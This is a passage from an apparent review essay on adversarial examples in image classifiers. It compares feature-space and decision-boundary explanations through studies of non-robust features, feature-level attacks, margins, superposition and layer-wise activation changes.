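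A third objection, from Nakkiran, concerns the definition of a non-robust feature. For any robust feature, one can define a non-robust one that gives the same values on all real images and differs only on other inputs. Every dataset therefore has non-robust features, so we learn nothing about CIFAR-10 from the claim that it has them. This is a fair criticism of the formal framework, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definition doesn't fully capture the intuitive idea. But the retraining results do not depend on the framework.

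Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, not that all do. Removing bugs such as overfitting will therefore not make networks robust as long as the networks still rely on fragile but useful patterns. They also saw support for their view in Nakkiran's results, where a new network learned nothing from the perturbations that failed to transfer to other networks. This is what one would expect if shared patterns cause transfer.

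The reply succeeds on that narrower claim. But the argument over features and bugs is about whether a perturbation contains patterns useful beyond the network it attacks, and it leaves open where inside that network the failure occurs. One of Nakkiran's perturbations might scramble f's activations in a way specific to f, which would be a bug in the encoder. A PGD perturbation might contain real ship patterns and still move the activations only slightly, across a nearby boundary. Neither Nakkiran nor Ilyas and colleagues measured how far their perturbations moved the activations.

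### Are non-robust features real?

If non-robust features are a real part of the data, other kinds of learning should find them useful too. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested this with three methods that learn from images without class labels. Contrastive learning trains an encoder to give similar features to altered copies of the same image. Masked image modelling trains a network to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion trains one to remove added noise.

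They used the matching method of Ilyas and colleagues to create robust and non-robust training sets, trained an encoder on each set with each method, and added a linear classifier. They divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with ordinary images. For each training set, they kept the lowest ratio across the three methods and ordinary supervised training, which uses class labels. On CIFAR-10, this lowest ratio was 0.791 for the robust set and 0.307 for the non-robust set. The non-robust images worked well for supervised learning but poorly for the other methods.

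Adversarial images also transferred poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same, although images made for one supervised network usually fooled supervised networks with other architectures. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method. They also found that the robust training set gave less protection than it seemed to. In one test, a supervised network trained on such a set kept only 12.37% accuracy under AutoAttack, a more reliable attack than PGD, with an L∞ limit of 4/255.

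These results weaken the claim that non-robust features are properties of images that any good learner would pick up. They weaken the feature-space account itself less, because the classifiers attacked in this debate are mostly supervised, and a pattern that such a classifier relies on can change what it detects even if the pattern is useless to a diffusion model. Requiring a feature to be useful under every training method is also a demanding test of whether it is real. Preserving a faint pattern that only helps predict a label would do little to help a model learn to fill in missing patches.

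### Attacks on intermediate layers transfer better

Ilyas and colleagues argued that perturbations transfer because networks trained on similar data learn similar fragile features, so a perturbation that reverses those features in one network also reverses them in others. They trained five architectures on the next-class images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial images.

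Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, took this idea inside the network. Their Activation Attack perturbs a source image I_s to reduce

J = ‖f_L(I_t) − f_L(I_s)‖₂,

where f_L gives the activations at layer L and I_t is an image of the target class. The goal is the one Sabour and colleagues pursued, but the purpose is to fool a second network that the attacker cannot inspect. Sabour and colleagues' images had done this only moderately well. On average, other networks misclassified 54% of them, usually without choosing the guide's class.

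Inkawhich and colleagues' strongest comparison was an attack that had won a 2017 competition. It takes the same kind of step as their own attack but follows the gradient of the classification loss. They perturbed images using one network and tested them on a separately trained ResNet-50, with an L∞ limit of 0.07, or about 18 brightness steps. The table gives the results for the best layer in each case.

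| Network used for the attack | Data | Any wrong class: loss attack | Any wrong class: Activation Attack | Target class: loss attack | Target class: Activation Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | CIFAR-10 | 84.12% | 91.49% | 42.53% | 75.13% |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 76.19% | 80.81% | 37.72% | 55.64% |
| DenseNet-121 | ImageNet | 47.75% | 80.58% | 2.25% | 2.57% |

Inkawhich and colleagues argue that networks with different designs learn similar intermediate features, so changing those features in one network also changes them in another. The CIFAR-10 results support this, because perturbations made on DenseNet-121 led a ResNet-50 to choose the intended class three times out of four. That would be unlikely if the perturbations had only exploited a peculiarity of DenseNet-121's head.

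Yet the argument also relies on decision boundaries, because one of the attack's stated assumptions is that the two networks arrange their classes and boundaries similarly in feature space. On ImageNet, the Activation Attack caused far more errors than the loss attack but hardly ever produced the target class, which Inkawhich and colleagues attributed to boundaries that differ more between the two networks. Changing the features was enough to make the second network misclassify the image, but which wrong class it predicted depended on its own boundaries.

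The best layer to attack also varied. On CIFAR-10 it was a late layer in DenseNet-121 and a middle one in VGG-19, while on ImageNet it was a fairly early layer in DenseNet-121. The best layers for CIFAR-10 separated the classes well, but the layer that separated them most was not always the best one to attack. Inkawhich and colleagues say they have no conclusive explanation.

### Feature attacks and ordinary attacks compared

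The attacks by Sabour and colleagues and by Inkawhich and colleagues show that small perturbations can substantially change a network's features but, like Xu and colleagues' attack, they don't show how FGSM or PGD succeeds. The gap in transfer between loss attacks and the Activation Attack even gives some reason to doubt that loss attacks change the features as thoroughly. If they did, switching to a feature objective should have made little difference. A supporter of the feature-space account could reply that the attacks differ in degree, because a loss attack has little left to gain once it has fooled the first network, while a matching attack keeps pulling the features closer to those of the target class.

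Sabour and colleagues compared the two kinds of attack. For the ordinary attack they used the method of Szegedy and colleagues, which looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label. The features of the resulting images were relatively far even from their nearest neighbour, whereas the features of the matched images lay among those of natural images.

Sabour and colleagues also measured the units active for both the source and altered images as a share of those active for either. At the fifth and last convolutional layer, this overlap was 70% after the ordinary attack and 33% after the matching attack. The ordinary attack therefore preserved more of the original activation pattern, but part of the gap probably arises because that attack is designed to find the smallest perturbation that works, while the matching attack can use its whole pixel allowance. The overlap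 also doesn't reflect how strongly each unit responds.

At FC7, the overlap was only 39% after the ordinary attack and 12% after the matching attack, so whether an ordinary attack seems to leave the features intact again depends on which layer is treated as the end of the encoder.

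## The case that both descriptions name the same displacement

When Sabour and colleagues ran an ordinary attack on CaffeNet, the set of active units changed at both layers they checked. The features had to change for the predicted class to change, because the head receives only the features and would have computed the same logits from the same features. The same argument applies at every complete cut, meaning any cut through the network that all information from the image must cross to reach the logits.

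VGG-16 has a complete cut after every layer. Residual networks such as ResNet-18 have skip connections, which carry activations around a block of layers, so a cut inside a block is complete only if it includes those activations. A summary of the features, such as a heatmap, can stay the same while the features change.

So the decision-space account cannot mean that the features stay unchanged. The feature-space account has a similar problem, because even a huge change in the features may not change the predicted class. Suppose a linear head computes ten logits from 512 features. The predicted class depends only on the differences between logits, and those depend on at most nine directions in feature space. An attacker could move the features any distance along the other 503 directions without changing the prediction. An attack's success depends on how far it moves the features towards a boundary,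 relative to their original distance from it.

### Margin and gain

With a linear head, both quantities have simple formulas. Logit i is wᵢ·φ(x) + bᵢ, where wᵢ is the head's weight vector for class i and bᵢ is a constant. The margin of the current class i over its rival j is

m = (wᵢ − wⱼ)·φ(x) + bᵢ − bⱼ.

The boundary between the two classes is flat in feature space, so the distance to it is the margin divided by the length of the weight difference:

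d_feature = m / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖₂.

This is the same geometry DeepFool uses for a linear classifier, with features in place of pixels. For a head with several layers, replacing the weight difference with the difference between the two logits' gradients gives an approximation.

The encoder determines how easily an attacker can cover that distance. A small perturbation δ moves the features by about J(x)δ, where J(x) is the same matrix of feature responses as before. Only movement at right angles to the boundary brings the features closer to it. If n is the unit vector in that direction, (wᵢ − wⱼ)/‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖₂, then the most that a perturbation of length 1 can achieve is

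gain = ‖J(x)ᵀn‖₂.

The distance from the image to the boundary is then roughly

d_image ≈ d_feature / gain.

This is the earlier formula for the distance in image space, margin / ‖J(x)ᵀg‖₂, with the head's gradient g separated into its length and its direction. The separation makes it possible to compare two networks that are equally easy to fool:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 6 | 0.6 |
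| Length of weight difference | 2 | 2 |
| Distance to boundary in feature space | 3 | 0.3 |
| Gain | 10 | 1 |
| Distance to boundary in image space | 0.3 | 0.3 |

In network A, the boundary is far from the features, but the encoder turns a small change in the image into a large change in the features, which fits the feature-space account. In network B, the encoder does not magnify the change, and the attack works because the boundary is close to the features, which fits the decision-space account.

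*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) discusses networks like A and points out that a classifier can be robust to changes in its features and still be easy to fool by changing the image, because nearby images may be far apart in feature space. The proposed remedy is to train the encoder under a Lipschitz limit, which caps how much it can stretch the distance between any two images.

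A Lipschitz limit also turns the rough formula into a guarantee. Suppose the logits never move more than L times as far as the image does. The gap between two logits then changes by at most √2 · L times the length of the perturbation. *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024) gives the resulting guarantee that no perturbation with an L2 length below √2/(2L) times the margin can change the answer. This guarantee is usually pessimistic because L has to cover the most sensitive direction at the most sensitive image.

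Researchers sometimes measure the encoder's contribution without reference to a decision boundary. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) defines an "effective perturbation budget" for the encoder, which is the farthest a perturbation of limited size can move the features. This distance includes movement in directions the head ignores, so it can be large even in a network that is hard to fool.

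*Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence about how the gain varies from image to image in adversarially trained networks. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues studied 32 such networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They estimated each test image's distance from the boundary with an attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation, then checked whether images with larger margins were also farther away. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when margin and distance put all the images in the same order, ranged from 0.68 to 0.85 for 30 of the networks and was 0.28 and 0.43 for the other two.

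If the gain and the length of the weight difference were the same for every image, the two orders would match perfectly. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that near a typical image these encoders stretch distances by a roughly constant factor, at least in the direction of the boundary. So within one robust network, the fragile images are mostly those with small margins. This may not hold for ordinary networks, where almost every image is vulnerable. It also doesn't establish whether the factor is nearer 1 or 10, which is the difference between networks A and B.

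### Changing the units of the features

That difference depends on the units of the features. If we multiply every feature in network B by 10 and divide every weight in its head by 10, every logit stays the same for every image, because each logit is a sum of weights times features plus a constant, and the two factors cancel. The network gives the same answers with the same confidence, and the same perturbations fool it. But its distance to the boundary in feature space is now 3 and its gain is 10, the same as network A's, so its failure now fits the description that applied to network A.

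Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) ran into the same problem in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, when they used distances to the boundary at hidden layers to predict how much worse a network would do on test images than on training images. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by any positive number and dividing the next layer's weights by the same number leaves the network's outputs unchanged but multiplies the distances at the first of those layers by that number.

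They solved this by dividing each distance by the spread of the features, which is the square root of the sum of every feature's variance across the training images. If network B's features have a spread of 0.6, the boundary, at a distance of 0.3, is half a spread away. Multiplying the features by 10 makes the distance 3 and the spread 6, so the ratio is still one half.

*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) describes this normalisation as only a partial fix. One reason to agree is that features can be rescaled separately. Suppose each of 512 features has a variance of 1, and the boundary between two classes depends on only one of them. Multiplying that feature by 10 and dividing the weights applied to it by 10 makes the distance to the boundary ten times as large, but raises the spread only from 22.6 to 24.7. The normalised distance grows about ninefold,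 even though the network still computes the same function.

Another option is to compare the change in an image's features with the length of its feature vector, or to measure the angle between the vectors before and after the attack. Multiplying all the features by 10 changes neither measure. *The Role of Feature Vector Scale in the Adversarial Vulnerability* (2025) used the angle to study a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, with images sorted into ten bands by the length of their feature vectors. Under FGSM, short vectors turned further than long ones, and the network misclassified images with short vectors more often. With 512 features, the error rate for ships was 60% in the third band and under 1% in the fourth.

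Geometry explains part of this. A sideways shift of 1 turns a vector of length 2 by 27 degrees, but a vector of length 10 by only 6. With a linear head, a short vector also tends to have a smaller margin than a long one pointing the same way. The images that failed most often were therefore the ones whose features changed most in relative terms, and probably also the ones closest to the boundary, so both accounts predict these failures.

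The dispute is still a real one, but a claim that an attack changed the features "a lot" or "a little" needs a stated comparison, such as the usual distance between the features of two images of the same class or of different classes. Sabour and colleagues' distance ratio includes such a comparison and would not change if every feature were ten times as large.

### Superposition and interference

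Superposition gives a more specific reason why the two accounts are hard to distinguish. In this literature, a "feature" is a property of the input, such as a texture or a class, that the network represents as a direction in a layer's activations. A layer with 512 dimensions can have only 512 directions at right angles to each other. If the network stores more features than that, some directions must overlap, so activating one feature partly activates others, an effect called interference.

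Suppose feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, a vector of length 1. The layer's activations h are the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ. Reading off feature j by projecting h onto its direction gives

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + (sum over all other features i of aᵢ × (vᵢ·vⱼ)).

The first term is the feature's real strength, and the rest is interference. On ordinary images most features are inactive, so the interference stays small. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, add that a network can learn negative constants that cancel small false activations. An attacker can overwhelm this protection by activating many overlapping features together. If 100 features each overlap with the target feature by 0.05, raising each by 0.1 adds 0.005 per feature to the target's activation, or 0.5 in total. This is the same arithmetic as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument,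 with features in place of pixels.

Both accounts can describe this attack. It changes the features in combinations that ordinary images don't produce. But no single feature changes much, and the predicted class flips because the classification head's class directions overlap.

### Attacks where the features are known

Stevinson and colleagues tested the idea in a small artificial network whose features they knew in advance. Each input is a list of numbers, each number is evidence for one of k classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence. A linear encoder compresses the list into m dimensions, fewer than k, and a linear head computes k logits. Because they could recalculate the correct answer after an attack, they could count a perturbation as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the correct one.

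For a given length, the perturbation δ that does most to raise class k over class j points in the direction

δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ),

where Wₑ is the encoder's weight matrix. The head supplies the difference wₖ − wⱼ, which is the vulnerable direction in feature space, and the encoder converts it into a change to the input. This is the vector J(x)ᵀg from the distance formula, and it is a product of the two parts of the network. Neither part has a perturbation of its own.

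The formula also predicts how an attack changes the evidence for classes other than the current class and the target. Suppose three classes share two feature dimensions, with class 1 along (1, 0) and class 2 along (0, 1). An attack from class 1 to class 2 pushes the features along (−1, 1). If class 3 lies along (1, 1)/√2, it has no overlap with that push, and the best attack does not change the evidence for class 3. If class 3 lies along (1, −1)/√2, the overlap is −√2, and the attack sharply lowers that evidence.

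Stevinson and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the perturbations given by the formula and those PGD found. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way and 0 for two at right angles. It was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. For random directions, it was about 0.

These figures look more impressive than they are. In a linear network the gradient of a margin is the same at every input, so an attack that follows gradients can hardly avoid the predicted direction. The formula would also hold in a network without any superposition. The better evidence comes from varying how many classes share each dimension. The table shows the share of inputs that the network still classified correctly under attack:

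| Dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

When there were as many dimensions as classes, the network learned directions at right angles to each other, and 1,000 attempts produced no perturbation that changed its answer without also changing the correct answer. In another test, Stevinson and colleagues forced one class to stay at right angles to the rest during training. Attacks between the remaining classes did not change the evidence for that class.

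The artificial networks also suggest why perturbations transfer. If one network's features are a rotated copy of another's, the features overlap by the same amounts, so the best perturbations are the same too. To make separately trained networks more alike, Stevinson and colleagues changed which inputs tended to be active together. When inputs are often active together, the network tends to learn an arrangement in which they interfere less, so the arrangement depends less on chance.

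When the inputs were independent, the networks arranged their features differently after each training run, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs of paired classes tended to occur together, 33% transferred. When one overall pattern linked all the classes, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred. This explanation is compatible with the one based on shared non-robust features, because both attribute transfer to what networks learn from similar data.

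### From artificial networks to image classifiers

The image experiments mainly use vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate them through a mechanism called attention instead of sliding filters across the image. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a bottleneck, a layer with few dimensions, just before the head. For every successful attack, they computed two numbers for each class.

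The comparison uses two numbers for each class. The first depends only on the head's weights and is the overlap between that class's weight vector and the difference between the weight vectors of the target and original classes. The second is an estimate, based on the perturbed pixels, of how much the perturbation raised or lowered that class's logit. The correlation between the two numbers was calculated across all classes except the target and the original, whose logits the attack moves by design. A high correlation means that the arrangement of the head's weights predicts how the attack changes the other classes' logits. In one example, an attack that changed the classification of an image from "truck" to "car" also lowered the logit for "horse" and raised the one for "ship".

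On CIFAR-10, the correlation fell from 0.89 with a two-dimensional bottleneck to 0.16 with a ten-dimensional one. The table shows results for the narrowest bottleneck (one dimension per five classes) and the widest (one per class), including a replication on ResNet-50, a convolutional network.

| Data | Network | Narrowest bottleneck | Widest bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 0.89 | 0.16 |
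| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| CIFAR-100 | Vision transformer | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 0.15 |

Another test on STL-10, a set of somewhat larger photographs, gave 0.83 and 0.18. The main results list this test with the vision transformers, but according to the training details it used a ResNet-50 because the dataset was too small for a transformer.

The vision transformer's ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped to 58.7% with the narrowest bottleneck, so its high correlation might have resulted from poor classification. The ResNet-50 replication addresses this concern, because the network's accuracy stayed at 94.5% or above and it showed the same trend. The replication covers ordinary accuracy, overlap between class directions, and the correlation, but not accuracy under attack.

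The trend is still weaker evidence than it seems, because part of it follows from the number of dimensions. If a perturbation moved the features straight towards the boundary, the two sets of numbers would be proportional and their correlation would be perfect. Even a random direction that leads towards the boundary is closer to the straight route when there are fewer dimensions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.64 in two dimensions but only 0.26 in ten. Some of the fall from 0.89 to 0.16 would therefore happen even if interference had no particular influence on PGD's perturbations.

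Real classifiers rarely have a two-dimensional bottleneck, so Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers without one. They increased weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, which makes networks use fewer of their available dimensions. As weight decay increased, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the features' variance fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Weight decay, a common training setting, can therefore produce the same pattern as a deliberate bottleneck.

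### Does adversarial training reduce superposition?

If interference makes networks vulnerable, making them robust should reduce interference. Gorton and Lewis first tested this in a toy network that compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and tries to reconstruct them. Rarer features led to more superposition and generally to more vulnerability. Adversarial training reduced both.

Gorton and Lewis then studied ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet against attacks of different strengths. Nobody can count a real network's features directly, so they used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that try to rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries in a large learned dictionary of directions. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations of more robust networks more accurately, whether they could use 8, 16 or 32 entries at a time. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition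 and say they can't think of another cause. But adversarial training might also make activations vary along fewer directions, which could make them easier to rebuild however much the features overlap.

The same tool gives a rough view of what an attack does inside the network. In the last of the four stages, ordinary images activated 126 dictionary entries on average, and PGD images activated 351, or 2.8 times as many. In the first three stages, the ratio was between about 1.2 and 1.4. This pattern would be expected if attacks build up interference from layer to layer, and it suggests that the late features change substantially. But FGSM images activated 128 entries in the last stage, hardly more than ordinary ones. An autoencoder might also activate extra entries simply because its inputs differ from its training data. The paper's description is also inconsistent, since it gives the four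 stages 256 to 2,048 channels, which are the sizes in ResNet-50, not ResNet-18.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that adversarial training reduces overlap between features because it makes a network abandon its non-robust features, leaving fewer to store. Elimadi used the same kind of toy network but multiplied the values of 30 of the 100 features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2, with the weak 70 standing in for non-robust features. After adversarial training, the network had dropped exactly those 70 at all four levels of sparsity (how rarely features are active). At the two highest levels, a normally trained network kept all 100.

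The result is clean partly because of the numbers chosen. The attacks had a length of about 1 or slightly more, which is 10% of the average input's length. A weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so an attack could completely overwhelm it, and the network lost little by giving it up. Real non-robust features, such as those that PGD exploits in photographs, help a classifier reach high accuracy, so dropping them makes it less accurate. Elimadi presents the toy setting as a limitation and suggests testing the idea on real networks with sparse autoencoders.

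### Sufficient, but not necessary

The experiments with artificial networks show that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but, as Stevinson and colleagues acknowledge, not that it is necessary. An attack uses whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation, and they expect interference to matter most where many features share little space.

Their own image results are evidence of another cause. Giving each class its own dimension had removed nearly all the vulnerability in the artificial network, but it made almost no difference in the vision transformer. When they widened the transformer's bottleneck on CIFAR-10 from two dimensions to ten, the average overlap between class directions fell from 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy under attack, with an L∞ limit of 2/255, rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%.

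Stevinson and colleagues interpret the flat line differently. Accuracy on blurred and noisy images rose from 50.2% to 77.2% as the bottleneck widened, and they argue that this contrast rules out a general lack of capacity as the cause of adversarial vulnerability. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the ten-dimensional version was so easy to fool. The cause could be interference in earlier layers, where they didn't measure it, or high gain unrelated to superposition.

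Goodfellow and colleagues' logistic regression is a simpler counterexample. It had a single weight vector, so there were no other class directions to overlap with, and it still misclassified almost every FGSM example. For large convolutional networks, the decisive experiment would be to reduce superposition directly and see whether robustness improves. Gorton and Lewis could do that in toy networks but had no way to do it in a real one.

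## How much the features change, and at which layers

Both accounts can describe an attack that works through superposition, but they differ on how far an attack should move a network's features. Suppose an attack makes a network classify a photograph of a lamp as a sofa. On the feature-space account, the photograph's features should move about as far as the features of lamps usually are from those of sofas, and end up among the latter. On the decision-space account, they should stay close to the features of other lamps and only narrowly cross the decision boundary.

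### Measures and baselines

The most direct measure is the relative change, which is the distance the features move divided by the length of the original feature vector:

‖φₗ(x + δ) − φₗ(x)‖ / ‖φₗ(x)‖,

where φₗ(x) stands for the activations at layer l. Researchers compute it with the L2 norm or the L1 norm. Cosine similarity ignores length and compares only directions (cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity). If an attack leaves the length of the feature vector unchanged, a cosine similarity of 0.9 corresponds to a relative L2 change of 0.45, and a similarity of 0.2 to a change of 1.26.

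These two measures show how far the features moved but not in which direction. One way to find the direction is to check the class of the clean image whose features at that layer are most similar to the adversarial image's. Another is to measure whether the attack raises or lowers the activation along concept directions, which are directions in a layer's activations that correspond to something recognisable, such as a windshield.

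A distance in feature space is hard to interpret without a baseline. One baseline is the distance that random noise of the same size as the attack moves the features, which shows the effect of any small change to the image. A second is the distance between natural images of different classes, which shows how far the features would have to move to resemble another class. Measured as cosine similarity, this second baseline is above zero, because ReLU removes negative activations and even unrelated feature vectors then overlap. If the activations before ReLU were independent draws from a normal distribution centered on zero, two unrelated vectors would have a similarity of about 0.32 after ReLU. If only one activation in ten were above zero, the similarity would be about 0.06.

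A linear head also sets a lower limit on how far the features must move to reach the boundary. If the head's bias terms are ignored, this minimum distance, as a fraction of the feature vector's length, equals the cosine of the angle between that vector and the weight difference wᵢ − wⱼ. If the cosine is 0.2, the features need to move by only 20% of their length, and their cosine similarity to the original features is still 0.98 at the boundary. An attacker who controls only the pixels usually can't move the features along the shortest path. Still, if the features move much farther than the minimum, crossing the boundary doesn't explain all of the change.

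### Growth from layer to layer

*Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017) compared how much an attack and random noise changed each layer of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. The test used 30 images and iterated FGSM with a limit of 16 brightness steps, about 16 times the limit in Goodfellow and colleagues' GoogLeNet example. The relative change, measured with the L1 norm, grew through the network. At the top layer, it was much larger for the attacked images than for images with Gaussian noise.

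Liao and colleagues found this while trying to explain why a denoiser trained to restore the original pixels of attacked images had failed as a defence. On a larger test set with the same limit, it reduced the average pixel error from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but Inception v3's accuracy fell from 14.4% to 13.8%. The remaining noise grew from layer to layer until it was almost as large as the change from the original attack. A second denoiser, trained to restore the logits, left more noise in the pixels than the attack had added, but it kept the change at the final layer close to that from random noise, and accuracy rose to 69.2%. Both tests used attacks that did not take the denoiser into account.

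The size of a perturbation in pixels is therefore a poor guide to its effect. The comparison at the final layer doesn't help distinguish between the two accounts, because any successful attack has to change the logits. The growth through earlier layers is better evidence for the feature-space account, since it suggests that the encoder has a high gain, meaning that a small change in the image moves the features a long way towards the boundary. However, relative change doesn't measure direction, so some of the growth may be in directions that don't affect the head's output.

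*Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) shows examples of this growth in individual feature maps. In one, a PGD attack with the same limit of 16 steps made a ResNet-50 mistake a digital clock for a space heater. A feature map from the middle of the network responded mainly to the clock in the clean photograph, but in the attacked one it was also active across irrelevant parts of the picture. Xie and colleagues argue that such false activations can overwhelm the real ones. Their evidence is visual, and they acknowledge that the noise is hard to measure or to compare between networks. Without maps for random noise, it is unclear how much of this extra activity is specific to attacks.

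Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024), in *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, measured the change on a much larger scale. They took 50 images from each of eight ImageNet classes and attacked five networks, aiming each image at each of the other seven classes. They made 42,000 attacked images using PGD, the closely related basic iterative method (BIM) and the Carlini-Wagner attack. In every network, the cosine similarity between clean and attacked activations fell with depth, and faster in later layers. Under BIM and PGD, it dropped to nearly 0.2 in the last tested layers of ResNet-50 and MobileNetV3.

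A similarity of 0.2 is far below the 0.98 in the shortest-route example, so the attacks probably changed these activations much more than they had to. But Mikriukov and colleagues did not compare the 0.2 with the similarity between two different photographs, which could be higher or lower depending on how many activations are zero. ResNet-50 also averages each 7-by-7 feature map into a single number before the head, which reduces 100,352 activations to 2,048. About 98% of the directions in which the maps can change therefore do not affect the logits, and some of the fall in similarity may be in those directions.

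### Leaving one class and entering another

A nearest-neighbour test avoids part of this problem because it compares attacked images with natural images of every class. *Diminishing the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations via Refining Feature Representation* (Asadi, Sarfi and colleagues, 2019) applied this test to a VGG-16 trained on MNIST digits, using attacks with an L∞ limit of 0.3. At several of the network's 13 convolutional layers, the researchers searched a sample of 200 training images per class for the one whose features were most similar to the attacked image's, then checked whether it showed the same digit.

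| Images | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 13 | Network's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.53% | 98.91% | 98.20% | 96.75% | 99.52% |
| FGSM | 69.19% | 44.51% | 26.35% | 23.29% | 19.94% |
| PGD | not reported | 18.45% | 7.61% | 4.82% | 3.89% |

Halfway through the convolutional layers, more than 80% of the PGD images already most closely resembled the wrong digit. By layer 13, the nearest neighbour was wrong almost as often as the network, so the fully connected layers added little to the failure. This is some of the clearest evidence that an attack can substantially change the convolutional features, and it is the opposite of what Bany Muhammad and Yeasin inferred for VGG-16 from two heatmap examples.

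The result may not carry over to photographs. A limit of 0.3 allows changes of about 77 brightness steps, which are easy to see on a digit. Asadi and colleagues also did not report how random noise of that size affects the nearest neighbours. The attacked image's features may be far from those of every natural image, as Sabour and colleagues found for ordinary attacks on CaffeNet. Its nearest neighbour may then be almost arbitrary, so a neighbour from the wrong class doesn't show that the features look like a normal example of that class.

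Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, measured whether attacked features come to resemble the target class. They trained small neural networks at several layers of DenseNet-121, VGG-19 and ResNet-50 to estimate the probability that a set of activations came from a given class. They defined "disruption" as the increase in the target class's probability after an attack. The attacks had a limit of 16 brightness steps.

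Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues compared an attack on the classification loss with one that maximises the target class's estimated probability at a chosen layer and also pushes the features away from their original values. The first attack caused the most disruption in the last layers of the network it was designed to fool. The second, when applied to the best middle layer, caused high disruption throughout the network.

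The difference also showed up when they tested the images on other networks. A ResNet-50 chose the intended class, out of 1,000, for 2.2% of the images made on DenseNet-121 with the loss attack and 30.9% of those made with the attack on a middle layer. When their earlier attack failed to make other networks choose a specific ImageNet class, Inkawhich and colleagues attributed this to differences between the networks' decision boundaries. The new result suggests that much of the problem was that the old attack, which copied the features of a single target image, did not capture what the class's features have in common.

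A large disruption in the last layers is weak evidence that attacks work by changing the network's features. The classifiers trained on those layers do nearly the same job as the network's head, so their predictions should change whenever an attack crosses the decision boundary. The smaller disruption in the middle layers is more informative. It suggests that ordinary attacks don't make the features there look much like the target class.

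This need not contradict the MNIST results, because the two tests measure different things. An attacked image can stop resembling its own class in the middle of the network and start to resemble the target class only near the end. In an extreme case, attacks on early layers made other networks misclassify many images, even though the features resembled the target class less and less in deeper layers. The perturbation grew, but not toward any particular class.

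Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues also measured something close to the distance between classes. At each layer, they counted the small attack steps needed to make an image's features a confident match for another class, then subtracted the number needed for the image's own class. The difference was positive at every layer in all three networks and generally smallest in VGG-19. Because it is counted in attack steps, it can't serve as a baseline for the relative changes that Liao and colleagues measured.

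### Promotion and suppression

An attack can reverse the order of two logits by promoting features that support the target class, suppressing features that support the original class, or doing both. In *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) first measured these effects in the image by removing the perturbation from one block of 13 by 13 pixels at a time. They recorded how much the original class's logit recovered and how much the target's fell. In an attack that caused a badger to be classified as a "computer", the perturbations in most blocks mainly promoted the target class.

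They then looked for the same effects inside a ResNet-152, using images in which people had labelled colours, textures, parts and objects. They called a channel a detector for a concept if the regions where it was most active overlapped enough with the regions labelled as that concept. In the last convolutional layer, an attack that made the network classify a table lamp as a "studio couch" weakened the responses of lamp detectors and strengthened those of sofa detectors. An attack that changed "airliner" to "seashore" did the same with airplane and beach detectors. The changes in early layers were subtler.

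A sofa detector responded to a photograph of a lamp, as the feature-space account predicts. But these are only two examples, and a channel needed only 4% overlap to count as a detector. The layer also sits just before the averaging step and the linear head, so the couch logit can overtake the lamp logit only if some channels that favour "couch" rise or some that favour "lamp" fall. The attack therefore had to promote or suppress some channels here, but not necessarily channels that match the objects people see.

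Chitic, Topal and Leprévost (2022), in *Empirical Perturbation Analysis of Two Adversarial Attacks*, counted these changes in ten ImageNet networks, at the layer just before the logits. They compared BIM, which follows the network's gradients, with an evolutionary algorithm that uses only the output probabilities. Both attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 brightness steps. Chitic and colleagues kept only images for which both attacks brought the target class to a probability of at least 0.999, which left 437 images per attack.

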